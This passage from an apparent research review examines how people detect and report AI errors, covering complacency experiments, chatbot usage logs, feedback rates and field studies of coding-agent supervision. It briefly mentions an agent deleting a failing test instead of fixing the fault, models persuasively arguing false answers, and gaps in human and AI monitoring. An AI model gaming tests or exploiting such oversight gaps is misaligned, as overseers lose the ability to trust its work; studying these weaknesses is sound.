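That choice probably makes users look more watchful than they are, because people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and found that they missed a larger share of targets when targets seldom appeared. This prevalence effect worries people who run baggage checks and cancer screening, where few images contain a target. A likely reason for the effect is that after many empty images, searchers give up sooner and become more willing to decide that nothing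 is there. Gouraud and colleagues cite a similar result from a test of sustained attention, in which people detected a larger share of signals when signals were more likely.

Because of the prevalence effect, people could catch a smaller share of a system's errors as it becomes more reliable, even if their trust in it doesn't change. Suppose a scribe's developer reduces the share of notes with a wrong dose from one in 20 to one in 1,000. A doctor who remains just as suspicious of the software may still catch a smaller share of the wrong doses, because she sees so many correct ones in between. The developer could not detect this by surveying doctors about their trust.

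Parasuraman and colleagues' early results don't neatly fit this pattern, since people who faced seven failures per ten-minute block did no better than people who faced two. But even two failures per block is frequent, and rarity may matter only when failures are much less common.

### Whether trust is the cause

In Bailey and Scerbo's studies, trust rose and monitoring got worse as the system became more reliable. Bailey's (2004) doctoral dissertation on two similar studies, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, also found that people who said they trusted automation more, had more confidence in it, and used it more often were worse at monitoring overall. Both findings are consistent with trust making people careless, but also with reliability separately raising trust and making failures too rare to notice.

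Comparisons between people have a further weakness, because a questionnaire meant to measure complacency may only pick out inattentive people. MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, summarises a study of 40 undergraduates who filled in a questionnaire about how prone they were to complacency. High scorers were worse at monitoring an automated system, but they were also worse at tracking a target by hand, a task with no automation to trust. Their complacency scores correlated strongly with measures of how easily they got bored (0.60) and how often they had everyday lapses of attention (0.71).

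In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tracked trust across a series of decisions. Twenty doctors each worked through 30 patient cases with an AI system that was right 71% of the time. For each case they chose a diagnosis, saw the AI's suggestion and its stated confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When doctors initially disagreed with a wrong suggestion, they switched to it 26% of the time if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. But doctors with low trust rejected 68% of the correct suggestions they had initially disagreed with, compared with 40% otherwise.

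Because the doctors rated their trust before making the next decision, the decision can't have influenced the rating. But the researchers did not assign trust at random, and they pooled decisions from different people. Doctors who are unsure of their own diagnoses may trust the AI more and defer to it more often. In that case, making them trust the AI less would not make them better at recognising its mistakes.

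In at least one study, people adjusted their trust as an automated aid became more or less reliable, but those adjustments did not significantly predict how well they spotted the aid's failures (Merritt and colleagues, cited in Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*).

Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows how excluding participants can remove evidence of overreliance. They asked 36 students to sort shapes with help from an aid that was right 82% of the time. Before analysing the results, they excluded four students who were wrong on more than half of the difficult shapes when this aid misled them, on the grounds that these students were not engaging with the task. That may be true, but people who rely too much on a usually reliable aid also follow it when it is wrong, so an experiment that excludes such people will underestimate overreliance.

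A proper test of trust would give everyone the same system and change only what they believe about it. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers that did almost this. Each participant heard that an automated warehouse aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, but it was 75% reliable for everyone. After using it, the 60% and 75% groups underestimated its reliability, while the 90% group judged it more accurately. This shows that what people hear about a system beforehand can still affect their beliefs about it after they have used it. However, the reported result covers only those beliefs, so it doesn't show whether the 90% group caught fewer errors.

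### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Participants in the flight simulator had to look for failures. An AI assistant's mistake is often already visible, as a suggested diagnosis or a sentence in a draft, and the user can read it and still accept it. Accepting it is automation bias rather than complacency, although the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* argues that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

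Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct at first, and later some were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience became much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, though the most experienced lost less accuracy than the others. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a more recent randomised trial in which a language model's wrong advice misled doctors despite their training in AI literacy.

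In a study closer to the scribe example, Biro and colleagues (2025) had primary-care doctors review AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained errors. The doctors missed most of the errors and sent some of the faulty drafts unchanged. No one else would have read the replies before the patient did, so only the patient could have noticed and reported the errors the doctors missed.

These experiments show that wrong advice can mislead professionals, but not that growing trust was responsible. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study saw correct suggestions first, which may have increased their trust. To test this, researchers would need to give a second group early suggestions that were often wrong, then compare how both groups handled the same later mistakes. Doctors might also overlook just as many errors in replies drafted by a colleague as in those drafted by AI. Sánchez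 concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

AI can also improve doctors' performance overall while making them worse at catching its mistakes. Sánchez reports on a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. A hospital could reasonably adopt such a system on that result, but it would be unwise to count on the radiologists to report the cancers the system misses.

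### Assistants that were always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison that the radiology study lacked. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers told some participants the correct answer after each conversation and gave others no feedback.

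The third of the paper's four experiments is the most informative. It randomly assigned 420 students to conditions, although about half saw only a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. The fifth question was always one that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the model argued for the wrong answer. Among the students who had conversations, these shares gave up their correct answer:

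| Model's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

When students received feedback, a system's perfect record made them about three times as likely to accept its next wrong answer. This is good evidence that reliability makes people more vulnerable to a system's errors, because the researchers assigned the record at random and everyone then faced the same kind of error. Without feedback, students were less likely to accept the wrong answer after a perfect record, but the difference was not statistically significant. A track record seems to affect people only if they can learn what it is.

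The results were even starker in an earlier experiment with 128 students, who received no feedback and had low confidence on the fifth question. On that question, students changed their answer in response to the model in 90% of cases after it had been right four times and in 89% after it had been wrong four times.

Students did resist some of the false claims. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, when the model disagreed with a student on one of the first four questions, it persuaded the student 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. Yet students who had just heard four false arguments were no more cautious in the fifth conversation than those who had heard four true ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the model was unreliable.

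This pattern is discouraging for anyone who depends on error reports. A user may reject one wrong answer after another but treat each as an isolated disagreement, and so have no particular reason to complain about the system or to check its next answer more carefully.

The study's evidence that trust grows with use is also mixed. In the fourth experiment, which recruited adults online and gave everyone feedback, the AI model changed people's minds in 83% of disagreements in the first conversation. After four conversations in which it had been right, the figure was 90%, which was not a significant increase. A second comparison, which adjusted for how often the model was arguing for the truth, did find a rise, from 74% to 90%. After a mixed record, the figure was 55%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these assistants starts high and is lost rather than gained. If so, a new product's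 users may miss many of its errors from the beginning, and a developer cannot use complaints from the first months as a baseline on the assumption that users were more vigilant then.

Ordinary assistants may mislead people less often than this. The researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible, allowed it to make false statements, and paid participants nothing extra for being right. Participants also had only five short conversations about physics puzzles, whereas people may use an assistant for months in their own work. But the lack of feedback, which mattered most to the result, is common in real use. Someone who asks a chatbot about a historical event or a difficult relationship may never learn whether the answer was right.

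### When errors put people off

People are less willing to use a system when they know it has made more mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at drawing ten diagrams, of which it failed at one, three or five, depending on the group. Participants could then bid money for a chance to use the tool, with a prize of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Whether the tool had failed at simple or complicated diagrams made no significant difference.

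Since the researchers assigned the number of errors at random, this is solid evidence that seeing errors reduces reliance. The effect was fairly small, however. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often for them as in the demonstration, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. Their bids fell by only six cents. The experiment also did not test whether people notice errors, because it showed participants whether each attempt had succeeded and then gave them a summary of the results.

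*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied people who did have to judge the answers and were very good at it. In its tournaments, 23 experienced quiz players formed nine teams and worked with a selection of 16 AI programs. On some questions, the human players first agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two of the programs and gave a final answer. When the players were right at first, the AI suggestions led them to switch to a wrong answer only 1.7% of the time. This rose to more than 10% when both programs gave the same wrong answer.

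The teams also got better with practice. When their two AI teammates disagreed, the share of cases in which the players chose the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament, so experience with a system does not always dull people's judgement. The players were skilled, discussed each answer with teammates, competed for points and could see how well the AI programs were doing. Jones and colleagues' participants also judged the model better when they received feedback, so feedback may explain much of the contrast with the simulator studies.

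The 1.7% figure covers only questions that the players could already answer. In about half of the cases, they had no answer or were not confident in one, and they adopted an AI suggestion 96% of the time. The AI was wrong in roughly a quarter of these cases. Accepting its answer may still have been sensible, since a doubtful answer in a quiz is better than none. But these players could not have reported the errors as they happened, because they had no better answer to compare them with, and many people who consult a chatbot are in the same position.

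On other questions, the AI programs could answer without consulting anyone, and teams could mute a program that was losing them points. A program's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team muted it. When one program answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence and the correct answer was Christ, its team immediately asked to mute it. But 73% of muting decisions came later than they ideally should have. Developers could record muting as implicit feedback, but in this tournament it would usually have arrived after the program had made several mistakes.

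### From noticing an error to reporting it

Almost none of these experiments measured whether people would report the errors they noticed. Participants showed they had detected a failure by pressing a key to correct a gauge or by keeping their own answer. Both were part of the task and took little effort. The everyday equivalent is a doctor correcting a wrong dose without reporting the error.

Another experiment in Parasuraman and colleagues' 1992 report is a partial exception. The researchers automated a different one of three flight tasks for each of three groups of six people and added small deviations to the automation's performance. They asked participants to note any deviations and report them after each block. People reported 50% of the deviations when the automation did the tracking, 40% when it monitored the gauges and 25% when it managed the fuel. These figures come close to a capture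 rate, but they are very rough because each group had only six people. They are probably also higher than a developer could expect in practice, because these participants knew the researchers wanted reports and someone was ready to record them.

Jones and colleagues did not ask participants to report individual errors. Instead, as in a customer satisfaction survey, they asked them at the end to rate how often the adviser had said something incorrect, on a scale from 1 to 7. With feedback, the average ratings were 3.0 for the model that had been right in all four early conversations, 4.6 for the one that had been right in half of them and 5.6 for the one that had been right in none. Without feedback, they were 3.0, 4.0 and 4.0. Participants without feedback could tell that something was wrong with the two worse models, but they did not rate the worst model any lower than the one that had been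 right half the time. In the larger third experiment, participants without feedback did not reliably distinguish even the best model from the worst on this question.

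## Usage logs: how many AI failures draw a complaint or rating

People in experiments know that researchers are watching them. Usage logs record how people behave in ordinary use, when nobody has asked them to look for mistakes. But researchers didn't plant the failures in a log, so they have to find them before counting how many drew a complaint.

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examines 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Potts and Sudhof drew their sample at random from the English conversations, after removing immediate refusals and explicit or adversarial exchanges.

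Potts and Sudhof found a failure in 62,557 conversations, or 63%. In 79% of these the failure was invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. It was visible in 12%, where the user corrected the chatbot, complained or restated the request. The remaining 9% were mixed, because the user objected to one problem but not to another. They conclude that a monitoring system that looks for overt objections would catch only 12% of failures. However, the mixed conversations also contain an objection, so such a system could flag as many as 21%.

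### How failures stay invisible

Potts and Sudhof sorted the invisible failures into eight patterns. Each of the three most common ones occurred more often than visible failure did:

- In a "walkaway", the user stops writing although the chatbot has not met the request.
- In a "silent mismatch", the chatbot gives a competent answer to a different question from the one the user meant, and neither side points this out.
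- In a "confidence trap", the chatbot states something false with complete assurance and the user accepts it.

These patterns prevent reports in different ways. A user caught in a confidence trap hasn't detected the error, while one who walks away may know the answer was useless but see no reason to tell a chatbot. The 79% therefore combines failures that users missed with failures they noticed but didn't report, and the conversation log is often not enough to tell the two apart.

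### How far to trust the 79%

Checking one conversation properly can take extensive research, so Potts and Sudhof used AI models to label the conversations. Three models read each conversation and tagged it with signals from a list of 63, such as a factual error or a correction by the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then read a short report of those tags, but not the conversation, and decided whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted to it.

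The researchers chose this indirect method because it made the models agree more. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance matches and equals 1 when two raters always agree. On the type of failure, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.84 when they worked from the tag reports and 0.62 when they read only the conversations. For walkaways, the scores were 0.81 and 0.16. The higher scores are weaker evidence than they look, because both models read the same summary and an error in it could lead them to the same wrong answer. The scores also compare the models with each other, not with human reviewers.

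The models were better at recognising a user's reaction than a chatbot's mistake. Their kappa was 0.70 for whether the user had corrected the AI, but 0.49 for whether an answer contained a factual error and 0.20 for whether the AI had made an unstated assumption. The count of visible failures is therefore probably more reliable than the count of all failures, and the invisible share depends on both counts.

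A bigger problem is that users sent only one message in 63% of the conversations. They had no later turn in which to object, so almost any failure in these conversations counts as invisible. A person who got a good answer and left also looks the same in the log as one who gave up. In conversations with more than one turn, the invisible share falls to 50%. That is a better estimate of how often people don't object to a failure when they have a chance to respond, although people may also keep writing because something went wrong. A companion study, *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), found that the share also varies with skill, from 85.6% among the least fluent users to 22.1% among highly fluent ones.

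Both researchers work for Bigspin AI, which monitors AI products and stands to gain if developers believe they miss most failures. The researchers have published their code and data, so others can check the labels.

### The rerun with newer models

The answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. Potts and Sudhof therefore gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and labelled the new answers in the same way. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%. But the share of answers that gave users more than they had asked for rose from 17% with the original models to 28% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

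Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this reveals almost nothing about users, because none saw the new answers or had a chance to object to them. The fall in the failure rate is more informative, though Opus 4.6 was now grading its own answers and those of similar models. Potts and Sudhof had argued that it could reliably find failures in WildChat because it was much more capable than the models it was judging, but it no longer had that advantage.

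### How often people click the button

Several organisations have published how often users rate an AI product's output. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) covers nine weeks of logs from an internal coding assistant at Google. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues ran a public website where an AI program comments on research papers (*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, 2026). *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that a Brussels hospital built into its patient records, tried with 28 doctors and then opened to all staff. Hong, Zeng and colleagues counted signs of dissatisfaction with a Chinese assistant (*UXBench*, 2026), and *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) gives older figures for the chatbot BlenderBot.

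| Product | Share that users rated | Share that users rated negatively |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital assistant, pilot | 5.8% of answers | 2.7% |
| BlenderBot, 2022 | 4.8% of messages | 2.2% |
| Paper-review website | 2.5% of comments | 1.0% |
| Hospital assistant, routine use | under 1% of answers | about 0.5% |
| Google's coding assistant | 0.6% of turns | not given |
| Chinese assistant | not given | 0.16% of sessions |

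When comparing these rates, it matters whether they count turns or conversations. The 0.6% of turns at Google came from 2% of conversations, and BlenderBot's users left at least one rating in 19% of their conversations.

These percentages are shares of all outputs, including good ones, so they don't directly measure the capture rate, which is the share of errors that users report. They do set an upper limit on it for any given error rate. About 0.5% of the hospital assistant's answers in routine use drew a negative rating. Even if each of those ratings marked a separate, genuine error, staff reported at most half of the errors if 1% of the answers were wrong, and at most a tenth if 5% were wrong.

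A pilot can also overstate how often users will rate answers. At the hospital, the share of answers with a rating fell by more than four fifths once the assistant was in general use. Griot and colleagues suspect that the pilot rate was unusually high because the doctors were volunteers and knew they were being studied. The negative share of ratings rose slightly, from 47% to 53%. Most of the later users, who included nurses and students, had not taken part in the pilot, so the comparison isn't evidence that individual doctors grew complacent.

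### Complaints without a click

Most people who are unhappy with a chatbot's answer don't rate it, but some show their displeasure in their next message. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the tone of programmers' replies to a chatbot's answers. The method works only if the programmer sends a second message, so it could cover about 67% of conversations, while 2% had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

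Most of the model's labels carried little useful information, however. It labelled about three quarters of all turns neutral, 7% negative and 1% positive. The researchers still got some signal on 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as from the buttons. When two of them labelled a sample by hand, the model's labels matched theirs 75% of the time. The model had particular trouble with pasted error messages, which look negative whatever the programmer feels, so the researchers added a step that removed them.

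Like a rating, a user's tone shows only what they thought of the answer. Nam and colleagues note that a programmer may be annoyed by a correct answer or happy with a subtly wrong one. Tone can therefore reveal failures that users noticed and did not report, but not those they missed.

Hong and colleagues found an even wider gap between dislikes and other possible signs of failure. In 40,000 sessions, users clicked "dislike" 65 times and complained in words 199 times. They repeated a request 10,337 times and rephrased one 4,773 times, or more than 200 repeated or reworded requests per dislike. Most of these are weaker evidence of failure than a dislike, since a user may repeat a request to get a second version or reword it after changing their mind.

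Software can easily miss even plain objections. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, then asked GPT-4o-mini to find the ones that contained feedback. It found 36% of them, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. Newer models probably do better, but a developer who searches logs this way has to allow for complaints the search misses as well as those users never made.

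### What the ratings mean

User ratings carry information about message quality. Paid reviewers who judged a sample of BlenderBot's messages were more likely to call a message "good" if a user had liked it, and much less likely if a user had disliked it.

Individual ratings can still be hard to interpret. In the Brussels pilot, one doctor gave an answer a thumbs-up but commented that it had not transcribed a surgical procedure accurately. Another marked a statement about palliative care as a hallucination because it appeared nowhere in the notes, then added that it was true. On the paper-review website, an AI model sorted the 283 negative votes by likely reason. It attributed 71% to unhelpful comments, such as false alarms and trivial complaints, and 22% to the paper's author dismissing a correct comment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses ratings of Claude in which each vote applies to a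 whole conversation, so a thumbs-down does not show which answer was at fault.

### The dispute over learning from feedback

Collecting more user objections would do little good if they were mostly noise. Liu and colleagues tested their value by using them to train models. For each answer that a user had objected to, they had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements, one from the original request alone and one from the request and the objection. They then trained two small models on each kind of replacement.

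On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, the models that learned from the objections did better in three of four comparisons and about the same in the fourth. But on WildBench, whose tasks are longer and more complex, they did worse in all four, and in one case the score fell from 52 to 32. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. They also found that praise could be an unreliable sign of a good response, since some users thanked a chatbot for breaking its safety rules.

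Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the fault lies in how researchers measure improvement. They were defending their own earlier proposal to train models on user feedback. They asked a larger and a smaller model to revise faulty answers with and without seeing the user's objection, then had another model check whether each revision fixed the problem.

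| Faulty answers | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | Larger | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Smaller | 26% | 53% |
| Planted errors | Larger | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors | Smaller | 43% | 78% |

They then had a strong AI model judge which revision was better in the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. In the real conversations, the judge chose the revision that fixed the problem only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. It seemed to favour better style over corrected substance.

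The figures for real conversations are less reliable than those for planted errors. When a person checked whether the revisions had solved the problem, agreement with the model's verdict was high for planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but low for real conversations (0.24). However, the feedback on planted errors came from the model that had planted them, and it explained exactly how to fix each one, which few users do. Feedback that indicated only that something was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys, raised the share of fixed answers by three percentage points for the larger model and ten for the smaller one.

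Don-Yehiya and colleagues had also filtered the real feedback, keeping only objections that would apply to anyone asking the same question, which were 47.9% of the total. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not found an error that the developer should correct for everyone. Liu and colleagues left differing preferences to future work, and these preferences may account for some of the noise they found.

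The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Liu and colleagues' automated judge also preferred answers written without the objection, so the disagreement is mainly about whether to trust the judge. But bias in the judge can't easily explain all of Liu and colleagues' results, because GPT-4 graded both benchmarks and the models improved on one of them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers and did not train a model, so whether objections make good training data remains open. They have stronger evidence that an objection can help repair the answer it refers to.

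This study's finding about AI judges matters more for monitoring, because a developer who gets few complaints may want to have an AI model grade the conversations instead. The models in the study were worse at judging answers they could not fix without help. One judge's accuracy was 88% on errors it could repair unaided and 72% on those it could repair only with feedback. Users' reports are thus especially valuable for the failures that an automated grader is likely to miss.

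Hong and colleagues also found evidence that AI graders are too lenient. They gave 26 models equal numbers of exchanges that had pleased and displeased real users. The most accurate model overall, Claude Opus 4.7, identified 89% of the good exchanges but only 62% of the bad ones, and all 26 models were better at identifying good exchanges than bad ones. In Microsoft's tests on conversations with its Copilot assistant, ready-made reward models, which score answers during training, also predicted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings poorly.

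Training a model on users' reactions helps it detect bad exchanges. Hong and colleagues trained a model on about 17,000 rated exchanges, and it then recognised 72% of the bad ones. A developer could use such a model to extend a few thousand ratings to millions of unrated conversations. But the model learns to predict what displeases users, so it isn't trained to flag a confident error that users like.

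### Finding a kind of failure or measuring its rate

One clear report can reveal a fault even when few users give feedback. Users in the Brussels pilot rated only 47 of 815 answers, yet one doctor commented that the assistant seemed to have access to imaging reports but not to pathology. The team traced an omission of this kind to pathology results that the system had not indexed correctly.

Even a low capture rate can expose a common fault. If users independently report a share *c* of a fault's occurrences, the chance of at least one report after *n* occurrences is 1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*. At a capture rate of 0.5%, a fault that occurs 1,000 times has a 99% chance of producing at least one report, while one that occurs ten times has a 5% chance. Reports are therefore good at revealing frequent faults that people can recognise, provided someone reads them, but they often miss rare ones.

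Estimating how common a fault is takes more than counting reports, because users may report some faults more often than others. Suppose a chatbot invents 1,000 sources and gives 1,000 answers in the wrong language. If users report 0.1% of the invented sources and 2% of the wrong-language answers, the developer gets one report of the first fault and 20 of the second, although they are equally common. The Brussels doctors cited omission for six negative ratings and hallucination for only one. Griot and colleagues rightly decline to infer that hallucinations were rare, because so few answers were rated.

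Users also have nothing to rate when a system leaves something out. On the paper-review website, an author has no comment to vote against when the program behind it misses an error, and the program's best version missed 28% of the errors planted in a test.

Potts and Sudhof's data suggest that users are also more likely to complain about failures in some subjects than in others. Of the ten most common uses in their sample, software development had the strongest association with visible failure. Code often fails obviously, and programmers are used to reporting it. Silent mismatches were most closely associated with creative writing, where a user may accept a passable story that isn't the one they wanted. A developer who ranked problems by the number of complaints would probably keep improving help with code and miss the failures in creative writing.

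## Field studies: how checking changes with experience

Laboratory sessions are too short to show how people's checking changes over months of use. Field studies can last that long, but most record what users did, such as approving an action or editing a note, and not how many errors they missed.

### Programmers who stop approving each step

Coding agents are AI programs that edit files and run commands for a programmer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action. Users can turn on full auto-approval, which lets it act without asking, and can interrupt it while it works.

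Experienced users were more likely both to use full auto-approval and to interrupt the agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 used it in over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn is the work the agent does from when it starts until it stops.

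Anthropic suggests that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. At first they inspect each proposed action and so rarely need to interrupt, but later they let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The later approach could be better supervision, since approving dozens of harmless commands uses up attention needed for the few risky ones. Developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) similarly said they kept monitoring agents after handing over a task and intervened mainly when an agent strayed from what they had asked for. Of these developers, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

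The same figures could also mean that experienced users have stopped checking individual steps and now catch only the errors they can notice without doing so. A programmer who no longer reads each command will probably still notice an agent rewriting the wrong part of a program, but may not notice that it has deleted a failing test instead of fixing the fault.

We can't tell from interruption counts which of these is happening, partly because users have other ways to object. Suppose a study counts interruptions but not refusals of permission. A new user refuses permission in 15 of every 100 turns and interrupts in another five. After switching to auto-approval, the same user refuses nothing and interrupts in nine of every 100. The study would find that interruptions nearly doubled, although total objections fell from 20 to nine.

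The number of actions in a turn also affects the comparison. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of Claude Code, a typical instruction from a novice set off about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. If new and long-standing users differ by as much, long-standing users would interrupt less often per action, even though they interrupt more often per turn. Interrupting 9% of turns would mean 0.75 interruptions per 100 actions for them, compared with one per 100 for new users, who interrupt 5% of turns.

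Many interruptions are also unrelated to errors. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, a rate that stayed stable over time. But after about 46% of prompts, they waited for the agent to finish and then asked for a correction, and a count of interruptions would miss these requests. Users asked for corrections about equally often whether they shared the coding with the agent or left all of it to the agent. Yet the code written entirely by the agent introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for the shared work. The two kinds of project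 may have differed in other ways, but frequent objections did not guarantee that users caught the security faults.

Sometimes people intervene less because the agent has improved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A higher success rate is a good reason to intervene less, but Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so a mistake that both it and the employee missed would have counted as a success.

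The rise in auto-approval may also be partly due to who becomes an experienced user. Anthropic's comparison covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and it published the results five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have favoured auto-approval from the start, while people who distrusted the agent may have given up long before that point. Anthropic notes that some users may have changed a default setting that didn't suit them, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

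Difficult work seems to get less step-by-step supervision. When customers built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but in 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so users may know the fewest details of an agent's work on the tasks where it has the most chances to go wrong.

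### Skilled users and visible failures

Long use of a product is not the same as skill with it. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof, who also wrote the study of invisible failures, had AI models rate about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations for the user's skill and for signs of failure. They found failures in 64% of the most fluent users' conversations and 24% of the least fluent users'. Of those failures, 59% were visible among the most fluent users and 12% among the least fluent. In numbers of conversations, that gives:

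| Per 100 conversations | Most fluent users | Least fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| With a failure | 64 | 24 |
| Visible failure | 38 | 3 |
| Invisible failure | 14 | 21 |
| Some of each | 12 | under 1 |

The most fluent users had less than three times as many failed conversations as the least fluent, but 13 times as many in which the failure was visible. The least fluent users had fewer failures overall but more invisible ones. A developer who relied on complaints would therefore learn mostly about the problems of skilled users, who attempt more complex tasks.

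These differences also mean that complaints can fall when a product attracts new customers, even if no individual user becomes less watchful. Suppose half of all conversations come from the most fluent group and half from the least fluent. If the fluent share then drops to a quarter, visible failures fall by 43%, from about 20 to 12 per 100 conversations, while all failures fall by only 23%, from 44 to 34.

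The link between skill and visible failure is partly built into the ratings. The model that judged fluency looked for behaviour such as refining a request over several messages, and the strongest sign of low fluency was passive acceptance. An objection to an error therefore makes the failure visible and also makes the user look more fluent. Potts and Sudhof still found a link after adjusting for conversation length and task complexity, but that adjustment doesn't remove the overlap. Objections may also help the AI models detect failures, which would inflate the failure rate of users who object often.

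Potts and Sudhof compared separate conversations and did not follow anyone over time, though they write of users gaining experience. They also did not measure trust, which is different from skill. A skilled programmer may trust an agent with routine code so much that she doesn't read it, while a beginner may distrust every answer but be unable to tell which are wrong. The study gives developers a reason to find out who is complaining, but it doesn't show how one person's complaints change as their trust grows.

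Anthropic's expertise study has the same limitation. It compares about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by how much the user seemed to know about the task. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner. Among sessions that ran into trouble, experts still succeeded, with hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15%, compared with 4% for novices. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions without producing any code, while the other groups abandoned 5% to 7%.

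The people who struggle most are thus also the most likely to leave, and an abandoned session may be the only sign of failure they give. But the comparison measures how people handle visible problems more than whether they notice hidden ones. A session counted as troubled if it contained signs such as error messages, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. If someone accepted faulty code that ran without errors, the session might contain none of these signs, and saving the code to the project could even count as evidence of success.

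### The same reviewers over time

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 individuals who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Before such code becomes part of a project, a reviewer can approve it, request changes or comment on particular lines. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of reviewers' experience to 42.4% in the latest. Requests for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the effort reviewers put into line comments fell by 22%.

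Approval of the agents' code rose with a reviewer's experience rather than with the calendar date, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. Both findings are good evidence that the rise wasn't due to better agents, although the agents may have improved. The typical size of the agents' submissions also stayed the same, so reviewers weren't just getting smaller changes to approve, though a short change can still be difficult to check.

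This is the most direct field evidence that people scrutinise AI output less as they gain experience with it, but it doesn't establish that they missed more errors. Reviewers may have learned which kinds of agent code were safe to approve quickly, in which case commenting less would be reasonable. Testing the approved code would show whether later approvals let through more faults. Reviewers may also have commented less because they had more work. The time before a review arrived grew about 3.5-fold, which the study attributes to code waiting longer in the queue.

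A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), reports the same drift, but it doesn't independently confirm it because it uses the same 400 reviewers and 11,429 reviews. It adds a test of whether the wording of comments could reveal which reviewers have become habituated. A small neural network that compared the meaning and style of comments scored 0.74 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The same network scored 0.59 when it used four standard measures of language instead. A project could use such a tool to decide whose approvals to recheck, but not to conclude that a particular reviewer had stopped paying attention.

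### Doctors and AI-drafted notes

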